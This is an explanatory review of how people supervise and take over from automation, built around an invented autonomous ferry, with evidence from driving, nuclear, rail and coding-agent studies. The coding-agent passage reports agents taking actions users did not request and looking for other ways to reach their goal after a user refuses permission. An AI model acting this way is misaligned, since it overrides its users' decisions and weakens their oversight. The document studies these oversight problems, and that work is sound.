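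For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the automation by degree and by result, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is +1 if they agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on the main task by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
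| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The first three averages were statistically significant, and the workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold. These figures measure how consistently the results moved in one direction, but not how large the changes were, so a correlation of −0.34 could come from a trivial or disastrous loss of performance.

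The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected an action, where the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure appears to come from only two of the six experiments, so it is weak evidence. A plausible explanation is that people who choose actions themselves have to keep track of the situation. Onnasch and colleagues therefore advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever taking over by hand is a serious concern.

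Jamieson and Skraaning objected that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and in one of those, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no relationship between that performance and the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the predictions may hold for simple work that a student can learn in a few hours, but saw little evidence that they hold for complex work. Their own experiment with licensed nuclear crews found that situation awareness rose with automation.

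Wickens and colleagues criticised several features of that experiment, including the fact that the crews' support system never failed. They also noted that the crews' own ratings of feeling out of the loop followed the predicted trend. Jamieson and Skraaning gave the ratings little weight because measured performance did not change. Neither result settles the matter, because a crew can feel less involved and still perform well, especially while its support system is working.

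The argument has since turned to what counts as an automation failure. In 2024 Jamieson and Skraaning proposed a classification based on several airline accidents. Critics replied that some of its definitions overlapped, and one repeated that the nuclear experiment was too flawed to support a case against the lumberjack effect. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes a small laboratory built to study systemic failures, such as automatic systems that work against each other or automation that does not detect its own limits. Such experiments could answer Wickens's main objection, because the automation itself is at fault in them.

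How to divide the work is an urgent practical question in the nuclear industry, where *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) reports economic pressure to automate more as advanced reactors approach deployment. For partially automated driving, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed, with some studies reporting unsuitable levels of workload and others about the same workload as manual driving.

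A ferry team should test for this trade-off. It has been fairly consistent in simple tasks, and nobody has shown that professionals avoid it when the automation is wrong. If the AI chooses every manoeuvre, the team needs evidence that a supervisor can still take over. If the supervisor chooses, the team has to check that there is enough time to decide, and there isn't when a swimmer is 30 m away.

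### Small AI units under human direction

The supervisor could also stay active by directing the AI instead of approving its output. *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this. It comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic management.

Dettling and colleagues argue that supervisors cannot properly take responsibility for AI suggestions they don't understand, and that a passive role makes this worse by encouraging complacency and loss of skill. Explanations may help, but a person who only accepts or rejects suggestions is still passive. They therefore divide the AI into "interpretable primitives", a concept from Wahde and Virgolin. A primitive is an autonomous AI unit with a job so limited that people can easily understand its purpose and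 how it works. The person sets goals and priorities, chooses a strategy and decides which units to use, and the units carry out the subtasks.

The method has three steps, which they illustrate with railway traffic controllers dealing with a disruption:

1. Interview or observe the people who do the work, and record both their tasks and the goals behind them.
2. Arrange this material as a hierarchical task analysis.
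3. Start with the smallest subtasks and rate each one on three criteria. If a subtask falls short, rate the next level up, and continue until a unit scores high on all three.

The ratings are low, medium or high, and each criterion has two or three indicators.

| Criterion | What the team rates |
|---|---|
| Clarity of purpose | Does the unit contribute directly to a goal? Is it clear what it deals with? Does its name reveal its purpose? |
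| Process transparency | Does it perform one type of action, such as checking or comparing? Can the team name the information it needs? |
| Granularity | Does it have a clear start, end and result? Does it combine with other units without hidden side effects? Can a person manage it, and the combinations, without overload? |

Their bad example is "select the best rerouting strategy". It bundles several actions and trade-offs, so a controller could not easily tell why the AI preferred one route. Their good example is a unit that identifies the trains affected by a disruption. It needs the disruption's location and period and the trains' planned routes, and it applies a simple rule: include every train due to pass through the blocked section during that period. A controller can check the list, then decide which trains to hold and which to divert.

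On the ferry, the task "choose the best way past the kayaks" would fail for the same reason as the rerouting task. "List every craft that will come within 30 m of the ferry in the next 100 seconds" would be a better task. Other units could calculate the delay for each possible track or hold a chosen speed. During a canoe race, the supervisor might instruct the units to give way to all small craft for the next hour and accept late arrivals. The supervisor would then have an active part in every crossing without having to make a new decision within 86 seconds each time.

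The criteria can mislead when an AI interprets images. A neural network that classifies an object as a kayak or a buoy performs one type of action on one named input, so it could score well on both indicators of transparency even though nobody can follow how it reached its answer. The railway example avoids this problem because an ordinary database query could perform the task. Moving up the hierarchy helps only when a subtask is too fragmentary. If a subtask is opaque, the larger task that contains it will probably be opaque too, and the team may have to leave the work to a person or accept an AI they can't fully inspect.

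A related method from the same project examines the work left to the person. In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) argue that teams should settle the human role before they design an interface, because a good interface cannot fix a role that nobody can perform. For each subtask, the team lists AI functions that would support the person and others that would replace them, and describes the human task that each would leave. It then rates whether the person would still use the necessary knowledge regularly, and whether they would still gain experience, reflect on it and try out new ideas.

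Their invented example is a company that plans heating and ventilation systems. If AI analyses all the data from past projects, planners lose the knowledge they need to check its conclusions and to plan new systems. The final design therefore leaves that analysis to the planners. When they choose a system, they write down their hypotheses about each option, and the AI supplies evidence for and against each hypothesis. Similarly, a ferry supervisor could propose passing behind a group of kayaks, and the AI could point out that a ship is due.

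Dettling and colleagues say they have not yet built or evaluated a system with the method, and their claim that a passive role worsens the problems of opaque AI is an untested assumption. Directing many units could also overload a supervisor, and units that are simple alone may behave unexpectedly together. The researchers plan to evaluate the finished primitives on system performance and human acceptance. They should also measure whether the supervisor notices when a unit gives a wrong answer, since a controller who trusts the list of affected trains may not check whether any are missing.

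## Deciding when a person should intervene

After dividing the work, the team has to decide what should bring the supervisor into the AI's part. An intervention is any act by which a supervisor changes what the system does, from giving advice to taking over. A trigger is a condition that should lead to an intervention. Too few triggers will leave the AI without help in situations it can't handle alone, but supervisors will get used to dismissing triggers if there are too many.

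### Triggers and forms of intervention

The table matches common triggers with interventions. The ferry cases are invented.

| Trigger | Case on the ferry | Suitable intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry is about to leave its operational design domain | Fog is closing in | Stop further departures; take over any ferry that cannot finish its crossing |
| Low confidence | The AI cannot tell a buoy from a swimmer | Advice: the supervisor identifies the object |
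| Disagreement between models | The radar model places a kayak ahead and the camera model does not | The ferry slows down; the supervisor advises which model is right |
| No permitted move | Kayaks block the way out of the ship lane | Choose or specify a manoeuvre; take over if none works |
| An action that needs approval | Restarting after an emergency stop | Approval or veto |
| The supervisor sees trouble that the system has missed | A passenger is climbing the railing | Stop the ferry, then speak to the passenger |

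For most of these triggers, the ferry can send a request to intervene, which is a signal that a person needs to act. It can't send one for the passenger on the railing because it has not detected anything wrong.

*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) classifies remote operators' work by how much control they have over the vehicle. Besides remote assistance and remote driving, it describes "remote intervention", in which the operator overrides the vehicle without driving it, for example by bringing it to a safe halt or sounding its horn. An operator can give assistance when the vehicle sends a request or after noticing a problem on the screen, but Wolf and colleagues prefer the operator to wait for a request.

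One form of intervention can lead to another. *Who Will Drive Automated Vehicles?* (Schwindt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) describes a vehicle that can pass an obstacle only by breaking a traffic rule. The vehicle proposes manoeuvres, and the supervisor checks them and releases one. If none is suitable, the supervisor specifies another, perhaps by placing waypoints on the camera image. The supervisor can also drive the vehicle directly or put it in its minimal risk condition. Both research groups relied on published research and expert discussions, so their schemes are reasonable starting points, but neither group has shown that its scheme works in service.

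A ferry team could start with the intervention that requires the least control. A supervisor can often identify a buoy from one picture, but needs to know about nearby craft and the current to steer past it.

### Calling before the limit

If an autonomous ferry alerts its supervisor only as it leaves its operational design domain, the supervisor has no time to prepare. In *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) propose that a ship's automation must be able to predict reliably that it will not need help for a period longer than the operator's longest response time. If the crew sleeps during an ocean passage and needs 20 minutes to respond, the automation must predict at least 20 minutes ahead. It can therefore run unattended only in the part of its design domain where it can give that much warning.

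Suppose a ferry supervisor needs 60 seconds to respond. In clear weather, the sensors detect a stationary kayak at 250 m, which leaves 90 seconds before the ferry must brake. Fog shortens the detection range, and 60 seconds of warning requires a range of 25 + 2.5 × 60 = 175 m. The ferry could still stop by itself with a range of 100 m, so its design domain might include fog that thick. But the team should have the ferry call the supervisor before the range falls to 175 m.

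### Where triggers come from

The team can find triggers by working through a decision ladder and considering how each of the AI's steps could fail. In the earlier example, a kayak moving at 0.7 m/s would meet the ferry, while one moving at 1.4 m/s would cross well ahead of it. If the AI's estimate is too uncertain to rule out either speed, the ferry should slow down or prompt the supervisor to look. The AI's classification of the craft as a kayak or a canoe may be equally uncertain, but the distinction wouldn't change what the ferry does. A low-confidence trigger should therefore depend on whether the uncertainty affects the decision.

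A ladder covers only the situations the team chose to analyse, and a scenario catalogue can suggest others. Kettwich, Schrank and colleagues (2021) created a classification for a catalogue of more than 150 scenarios in the remote operation of automated vehicles. Its four main categories are the vehicle, the operator's workstation, the people the operator deals with, and the environment. *A Helping Human Hand* (2022), from the German Aerospace Center, presents scenarios for public transport.

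Using the same categories, the ferry team might list a failed thruster, a frozen video picture, a police boat ordering the ferry to stop, and drifting ice. For each scenario, the team asks what would reveal the problem, which intervention would solve it, and whether there would be enough time. The frozen picture might reveal a gap in the design, because the ferry's AI may be working perfectly and so would not alert the control room. The control room therefore needs its own check that new images are arriving.

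Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to find hazards in the way people and machines control a system. They list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, including the commands and feedback, and consider four ways each command could be unsafe. A supervisor also gives commands, so the same analysis applies to human interventions.

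| Unsafe control action | By the AI | By the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving a command that is needed | Does not brake for a kayak that it has taken for a wave | Does not stop the ferry when a passenger falls overboard |
| Giving a command that creates a hazard | Stops in front of a cargo ship | Restarts the ferry with a swimmer beside the hull |
| Giving a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | Starts braking after the last safe moment | Approves a passing manoeuvre after the gap has closed |
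| Ending a command too soon or continuing it too long | Speeds up before the kayak is clear | Keeps steering one ferry and neglects the others |

The team can turn each entry into a trigger or a limit on the intervention. For example, approvals could expire so that a late one has no effect, and the ferry could refuse to restart while its short-range sensors detect something beside the hull. The team also needs to look for causes. If the supervisor didn't stop the ferry because nothing indicated that a passenger had fallen, the ferry needs a sensor or an emergency button for passengers.

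### When a call is worth its cost

STPA identifies what could go wrong but does not calculate how likely a failure must be before a call is worthwhile. Suppose a crossing has a probability *p* of failing if nobody helps. A failure costs *L*, a call costs *c*, and the supervisor averts a share *s* of the failures. Without a call, the expected cost is *pL*. With a call, it is *c* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L*, because the supervisor cannot avert every failure. The ferry should call when the second amount is smaller:

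*c* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *c*/(*sL*).

Suppose a call does 1 unit of harm, counting the supervisor's time and any delay, and a failure such as blocking the ship lane does 500. If the supervisor averts 80% of failures, the ferry should call when it estimates the risk of failure to be above 1 ÷ (0.8 × 500) = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

The threshold rises as the supervisor becomes less able to help, and is 0.5% if the supervisor averts only 40% of failures. With a swimmer 30 m ahead and two seconds left, *s* is practically zero, so no level of risk justifies waiting for a person and the ferry has to brake by itself.

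For more serious failures, the threshold becomes very low. If a collision costs 100,000, the ferry should call when the risk exceeds 1 in 80,000, but the AI is unlikely to estimate such a small risk reliably. Even to be 95% confident that the true risk was below the 0.25% threshold, the team would need about 1,200 similar crossings without a failure. For the worst outcomes, a fixed rule is safer, such as stopping whenever the sensors detect a person in the water nearby.

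### The cost of false alarms

Suppose that 2 of every 1,000 crossings need help, and that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. For every 1,000 crossings, it correctly flags an average of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 and wrongly flags 0.02 × 998 ≈ 20. Only about 9% of its flags (1.9 ÷ 21.9) are therefore correct. Most are false alarms, even though the detector's error rates are low, because so few crossings need help.

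These calls can still be worthwhile because a 9% risk is about 35 times the threshold. The table compares the costs for 1,000 crossings using the same values as before.

| Policy | Cost of calls | Cost of remaining failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never call | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Call on every crossing | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Call when the detector flags a crossing | 22 | 240 | 262 |
| Use the same detector, but the supervisor averts only 40% of failures | 22 | 620 | 642 |

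Calling a supervisor at every crossing leads to a greater expected loss than never calling one, because the average risk of 0.2% is below the threshold. With the detector, false alarms directly add only about 20 units of loss. The greater danger is that supervisors come to expect false alarms and respond less carefully. In this example, halving the share of failures they avert adds 380 units.

The team could therefore consider a stricter detector that catches 80% of the crossings that need help and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the others. It would make about seven calls, and 24% of them would be right. If supervisors still averted 80% of the failures it caught, the total cost would be about 367. This is higher than the cost of the original detector with attentive supervisors but much lower than its cost once supervisors have stopped taking it seriously. The team needs to measure how supervisors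 respond after weeks of false alarms before it can choose between the detectors.

### Failures that raise no alarm

In one of every 10,000 crossings, the original detector misses a need for help. If the service makes 200 crossings a day, that is about once every 50 days. A low-confidence trigger won't catch the error if the AI is confident but wrong, as it may be when it mistakes a kayak for a wave. A disagreement trigger may not catch it either, because two models trained on the same pictures can make the same mistake.

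Rødseth and Wennersberg want to avoid the out-of-the-loop problem by leaving operators free to do other things while the automation is in control. They acknowledge that this works only if the automation can detect changing conditions in time. Continuous human monitoring is a weak remedy for errors the automation misses, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

A better safeguard is to add warnings that don't depend on the AI. The ferry could have a simple radar alarm, a stop button for passengers and a direct line from the quay attendant to the control room. Staff could also review a random sample of crossings that raised no alarm to see how often the detector misses something, which they couldn't learn from flagged crossings alone.

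The supervisor should also be able to stop a ferry without waiting for a request. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a fleet manager, who oversees all the vehicles, could do this because it takes little time, but they are unsure whether monitoring a whole fleet provides enough situation awareness. The manager might see the passenger on the railing but miss the cargo ship behind the ferry. The stop control should therefore show what else is nearby.

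### Wrong answers from the supervisor

Bringing in a person at the right time can still lead to a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board is examining a case in Austin, Texas. According to its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo vehicle stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. The vehicle sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus.

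There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. When the NTSB released this account in March 2026, it was still investigating the probable cause and did not explain why the assistant gave the wrong answer. Waymo had already notified regulators in December 2025 of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, after authorities began examining earlier incidents with school buses. In this incident, the automation had stopped safely for the bus, and the vehicle drove on because a human assistant gave the wrong answer.

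The threshold formula assumes that a call can only help. If the supervisor's response causes a failure in a share *h* of the calls where nothing would otherwise have gone wrong, the threshold becomes (*c* + *hL*)/((*s* + *h*)*L*). With *h* at 1% and the other values unchanged, the threshold is 6 ÷ 405, or about 1.5%, which is about six times the original. Even rare mistakes by the supervisor can therefore make it unwise to call the supervisor about small risks.

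The mistaken "no" in Austin let the vehicle pass children boarding a bus, whereas a mistaken "yes" would only have kept it waiting. A design team could require stronger evidence for an answer that sets a vehicle moving, such as a second person's agreement or confirmation from the vehicle's own sensors. It could also divide the question in two, since "no" might mean that the vehicle ahead was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Extra checks take time and may delay traffic, so the team should reserve them for answers that could send a vehicle into danger.

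### Approval prompts for software agents

Coding agents write programs, run commands and change files, and may pause for permission before an action. Developers who use them may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the actions are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that people approve without checking.

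In a more direct test from the same report, researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If *s* in the ferry formula took these values, the threshold for asking would rise from about 1.2% to 4% over a session.

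The results probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary work, because the testers were not protecting their own projects. People who had answered 50 prompts may also have been faster and less careful from the start. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic used the experiment to argue for an automated check that it sells as part of its product.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents produced. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This difference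 remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many actions they approve.

Fatigue and uninformative prompts are both likely reasons. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. A request to run a script may look routine even when the script deletes files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in current products show only the raw command on one line.

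Standing rules might reduce the number of decisions, but people may be reluctant to commit to them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Another group first set rules to allow, forbid or ask about types of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Participants in this group approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Some approvals may have been sensible, since one of the unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

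People also supervise agents by interrupting them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. New users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but users who no longer approve each action also have more occasion to interrupt, and the figures do not measure how many harmful actions they miss.

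In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers' most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% selected a risky or destructive command. Developers also wanted agents to pause before changing critical code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%). Asking a person to approve every command does little to catch a misunderstanding, because each command may look reasonable by itself.

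An agent could ask for approval of its plan, then ask again only if it departs from the plan or is about to do something hard to undo. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that they consider plans more carefully, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action. It also warns that agents look for another way to reach their goal after a user refuses permission. A user who refuses to let an agent delete a folder may therefore need to say whether they object to that command or to deleting the files at all.

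## Designing the takeover

A takeover is the most demanding intervention because the supervisor has to understand what is happening and then control a ferry that is already moving. A design team that treats the takeover as a single event may plan for little more than an alarm and a joystick. By dividing it into stages, the team can see which stages take the most time and where the takeover can fail.

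### From the request to handing back

| Stage | What can go wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | The supervisor is busy with another ferry and misses a message on the screen | Sound or vibration as well as a visual signal; a colleague who gets the request if nobody responds |
| Look | The supervisor opens the wrong ferry's camera or has to search for the hazard | The display switches to the right ferry and marks the kayak |
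| Understand | The supervisor sees the kayak but not the cargo ship behind it | One picture with nearby craft, the ferry's planned track and the reason for the request |
| Decide | The supervisor weighs too many options, or takes the first one without checking it | A few workable options, with the time left for each |
| Act | An unpractised supervisor steers too hard, or delayed video makes the ferry seem slow to respond | Simple commands, such as a new speed or waypoint; regular practice |
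| Confirm who has control | The supervisor and the AI both steer, or neither does | One switch for taking control, and a reply from the ferry that the switch has worked |
| Hand back | The AI resumes a plan that no longer fits, or the supervisor leaves too early | The AI shows its next manoeuvre before it regains control |

The stages can overlap, and a supervisor is often right to stop the ferry before fully understanding the problem. But every design should require confirmation of who has control. If the supervisor and the AI each leave the steering to the other for ten seconds at full speed, the ferry travels 25 m, which is also its stopping distance. Pilots prevent this with a spoken exchange in which one offers control, the other accepts it, and the first acknowledges. The ferry's display should show "supervisor in control" only after the ferry has reported the change, not as soon as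 somebody presses the switch.

### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeovers mostly in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the interval from a request, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The studies' 520 average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds.

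The table shows how much longer drivers needed to take over in one condition than in another, when both were tested in the same study. An asterisk marks results from five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Added to the mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A visual request only, instead of a sound or vibration* | 1.41 s |
| A long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s |
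| Eyes closed before the takeover* | 1.19 s |
| First takeover instead of the second | 1.00 s |
| No request | 0.58 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 s |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | 0.29 s |

Age had no consistent effect. The result for time budgets suggests that takeover time depends on motivation as well as ability. Drivers who have more time check their mirrors and adjust their seats before they take over. In one of the studies, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took an average of 19.8 seconds. A design team therefore can't treat an average from an urgent test as the time people need, or assume that ten more seconds of warning will leave drivers with ten more seconds to spare.

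Average takeover times also obscure the long tail of slow responses, which are the ones that cause collisions, and usually exclude drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis cannot establish how much time is safe. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and many tested the same people repeatedly, which makes responses faster.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and concludes that no fixed time budget for takeover suits every driver and situation. Too short a budget leads to abrupt reactions, while too long a budget may lead drivers to take the early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The paper proposes that the car predict how long the driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. The evidence for a best value between the two extremes is qualitative, so it does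 not establish how large the buffer should be.

Takeover time is also difficult to predict because its stages depend on different things. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better situation awareness looked up and pressed the takeover switch sooner, but situation awareness did little to help predict takeover time. A ferry team that measures only how quickly supervisors press the switch could therefore miss the slowest part of the takeover.

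### Why a fast takeover may be a poor one

Takeover time ends with the driver's first action, which may be the wrong one. Several studies in the meta-analysis found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but hazardously, braking or steering severely. Zhang and colleagues add that a short takeover time can indicate danger, because people respond fastest in emergencies.

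In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) examined 6,206 takeovers in partially automated cars on real roads, excluding those in which the driver simply wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. Many drivers intervened without any request. In about two thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted first and the system switched off afterwards, typically less than a tenth of a second later.

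The safety measure was time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. About three quarters of the closing conflicts ended within five seconds.

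These figures do not show that taking over made matters worse, because drivers tend to step in when a situation is deteriorating, and nobody knows what the system would have done otherwise. The drivers were also supposed to be watching the road throughout, so a shore supervisor called away from another ferry would probably need longer to get a conflict under control. In practice, a takeover should be measured until the danger has passed.

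Wang and Zhou also reviewed 323 cases in which a car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of them, the recorded data did not match the video. For instance, the vehicle ahead was missing from the data or appeared late. The recording equipment or the car could be at fault. If it was the car, these are more failures that raise no alarm.

### Regulation 157 and the Tempe crash

UN Regulation 157, which came into force on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020), sets rules for cars that keep their lane without the driver having to watch the road. When the system reaches a limit, it must issue a "transition demand" and keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over. It must escalate the warning after at most four seconds, and it switches off any film or game on the car's own displays. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a manoeuvre to minimise risk and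 brings itself to a stop. This manoeuvre normally begins no sooner than ten seconds after the demand, but it can begin sooner after a severe failure. When a limit is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it.

Ten seconds is well above the average of 2.72 seconds, but some drivers will need longer. The regulation requires the car to stop if nobody responds, so safety does not depend on every driver reacting in time. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, however. The original limit was 60 km/h, at which a car covers 167 m in ten seconds. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) lists amendments, in force since January 2023, that raise the limit to 130 km/h and add rules on changing lanes and on the manoeuvre itself. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m in ten seconds.

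An earlier crash shows what can happen without such a fallback. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash includes a timeline from the car's records.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The software classifies her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and does not predict that she will cross the car's path |
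| 1.2 s | The software recognises that a collision is imminent, but suppresses hard braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | The car begins to slow down and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 s after impact | The operator brakes |

The operator had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators had contributed. Uber had introduced the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking. It had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking, which left the operator as the fallback in an emergency, and the software gave its alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

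An alert at first detection might have been early enough. The car was roughly 111 m away, travelling at about 19.8 m/s. An average takeover of 2.7 seconds would have used about 54 m, leaving 57 m, and hard braking at 7 m/s² would have needed 28 m. This estimate is rough because the first touch of the brake is not full braking. A car that sounded an alert for every unclassified object would also do so constantly. The car could still have slowed down while its software had not yet classified the object, which would have given the operator more time without requiring a decision.

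### The ferry's time budget

In earlier examples the kayak was stationary or crossing the ferry's track. If it instead comes straight towards the ferry at 1.5 m/s while the ferry travels at 2.5 m/s, the gap closes at 4 m/s.

The ferry needs 20 seconds and 25 m to stop. The kayak covers another 30 m in that time, and the team wants 45 m left between them. Braking must therefore start when the gap is 25 + 30 + 45 = 100 m. The sensors detect the kayak at 250 m, which at a closing speed of 4 m/s leaves (250 − 100) ÷ 4 = 37.5 seconds before braking must start.

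Suppose a supervisor typically takes 2 seconds to notice the request, 5 to look, 10 to understand, 5 to decide, 3 to act and 2 to confirm who has control. The total is 27 seconds, which leaves 10.5 to spare. A supervisor who is busy with another ferry might take 10 seconds to notice and 20 to understand, for a total of 45. If the ferry waits for that supervisor, it will start braking 70 m from the kayak and stop 15 m away instead of 45 m.

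In the car study with a 60-second countdown, the standard deviation of takeover times was 9.3 seconds, or 47% of the mean. If the ferry's takeover times vary in the same proportion around a mean of 27 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, their median is about 24.4 seconds and their logarithm has a standard deviation of about 0.45. About 17% of takeovers would then take longer than 37.5 seconds, and 1% would take longer than 69 seconds, which is after the ferry and the kayak would meet, at 62.5 seconds.

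An automatic stop therefore has to be the default. The ferry should brake at 100 m unless the supervisor has confirmed control and given a command that keeps the two craft far enough apart. Taking control should not by itself cancel the stop, because a supervisor may press the switch quickly and still be working out what to do. The request should include a countdown to the stop, so the supervisor knows how much time is left to find a better option.

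The ferry can also give the supervisor more time by slowing down as soon as it detects the kayak. Slowing to 1.25 m/s takes 10 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 33.75 m. From that speed the ferry stops in 10 seconds over 6.25 m while the kayak covers 15 m, so with the same margin it has to start braking when the gap is 66.25 m. The supervisor now has 10 + (250 − 33.75 − 66.25) ÷ 2.75 = 64.5 seconds, and the share of late takeovers falls from 17% to about 1.5%. Slowing down delays the ferry by about half a minute if the supervisor uses all of that time. The real benefit would probably be smaller, since drivers who have more time also take longer.

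After the ferry starts braking, a supervisor who sees time to collision still falling may think the stop isn't working and swerve unnecessarily. Wang and Zhou show that, when the vehicle ahead is slower, time to collision rises only if braking is stronger than *c*²/*s*, where *c* is the closing speed and *s* is the gap. The same formula applies to the kayak while it keeps a constant speed. At 100 m, it gives 4² ÷ 100 = 0.16 m/s², but the ferry brakes at only 0.125 m/s². Time to collision therefore falls from 25 to 24 seconds over the first eight seconds of braking, then starts to rise. The display should show where the ferry will stop, which is a more useful guide here than time to collision.

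If the kayak keeps coming, it will reach the stopped ferry 30 seconds later. The supervisor can use that time to sound the horn or back away. Stopping may be the wrong choice in the ship lane, so if a kayak is ahead, the ferry should request help before it enters the lane.

### Alarm and control concepts for remote ship operators

Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, asks how an operator can catch up after a long quiet period or after working on another ship, and whether this takes six seconds or six minutes. An officer who has followed the situation from the bridge may need only seconds, but Porathe expects a remote operator who has been busy with another ship to need minutes. This is consistent with the NTNU experiment by Veitch and colleagues, in which supervising three vessels worsened performance.

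He proposes a "quickly getting into the loop" display, which appears with the alarm and contains only what the operator needs at that moment. In his example, an icon shows another ship approaching on the port bow, as it would look from the bridge. An orange border means that the operator does not have to act. A shrinking pie chart counts down to the supervised ship's automatic turn to starboard. The display also shows the weather, the automation's assessment of the situation and other possible manoeuvres, which the operator can select with a click.

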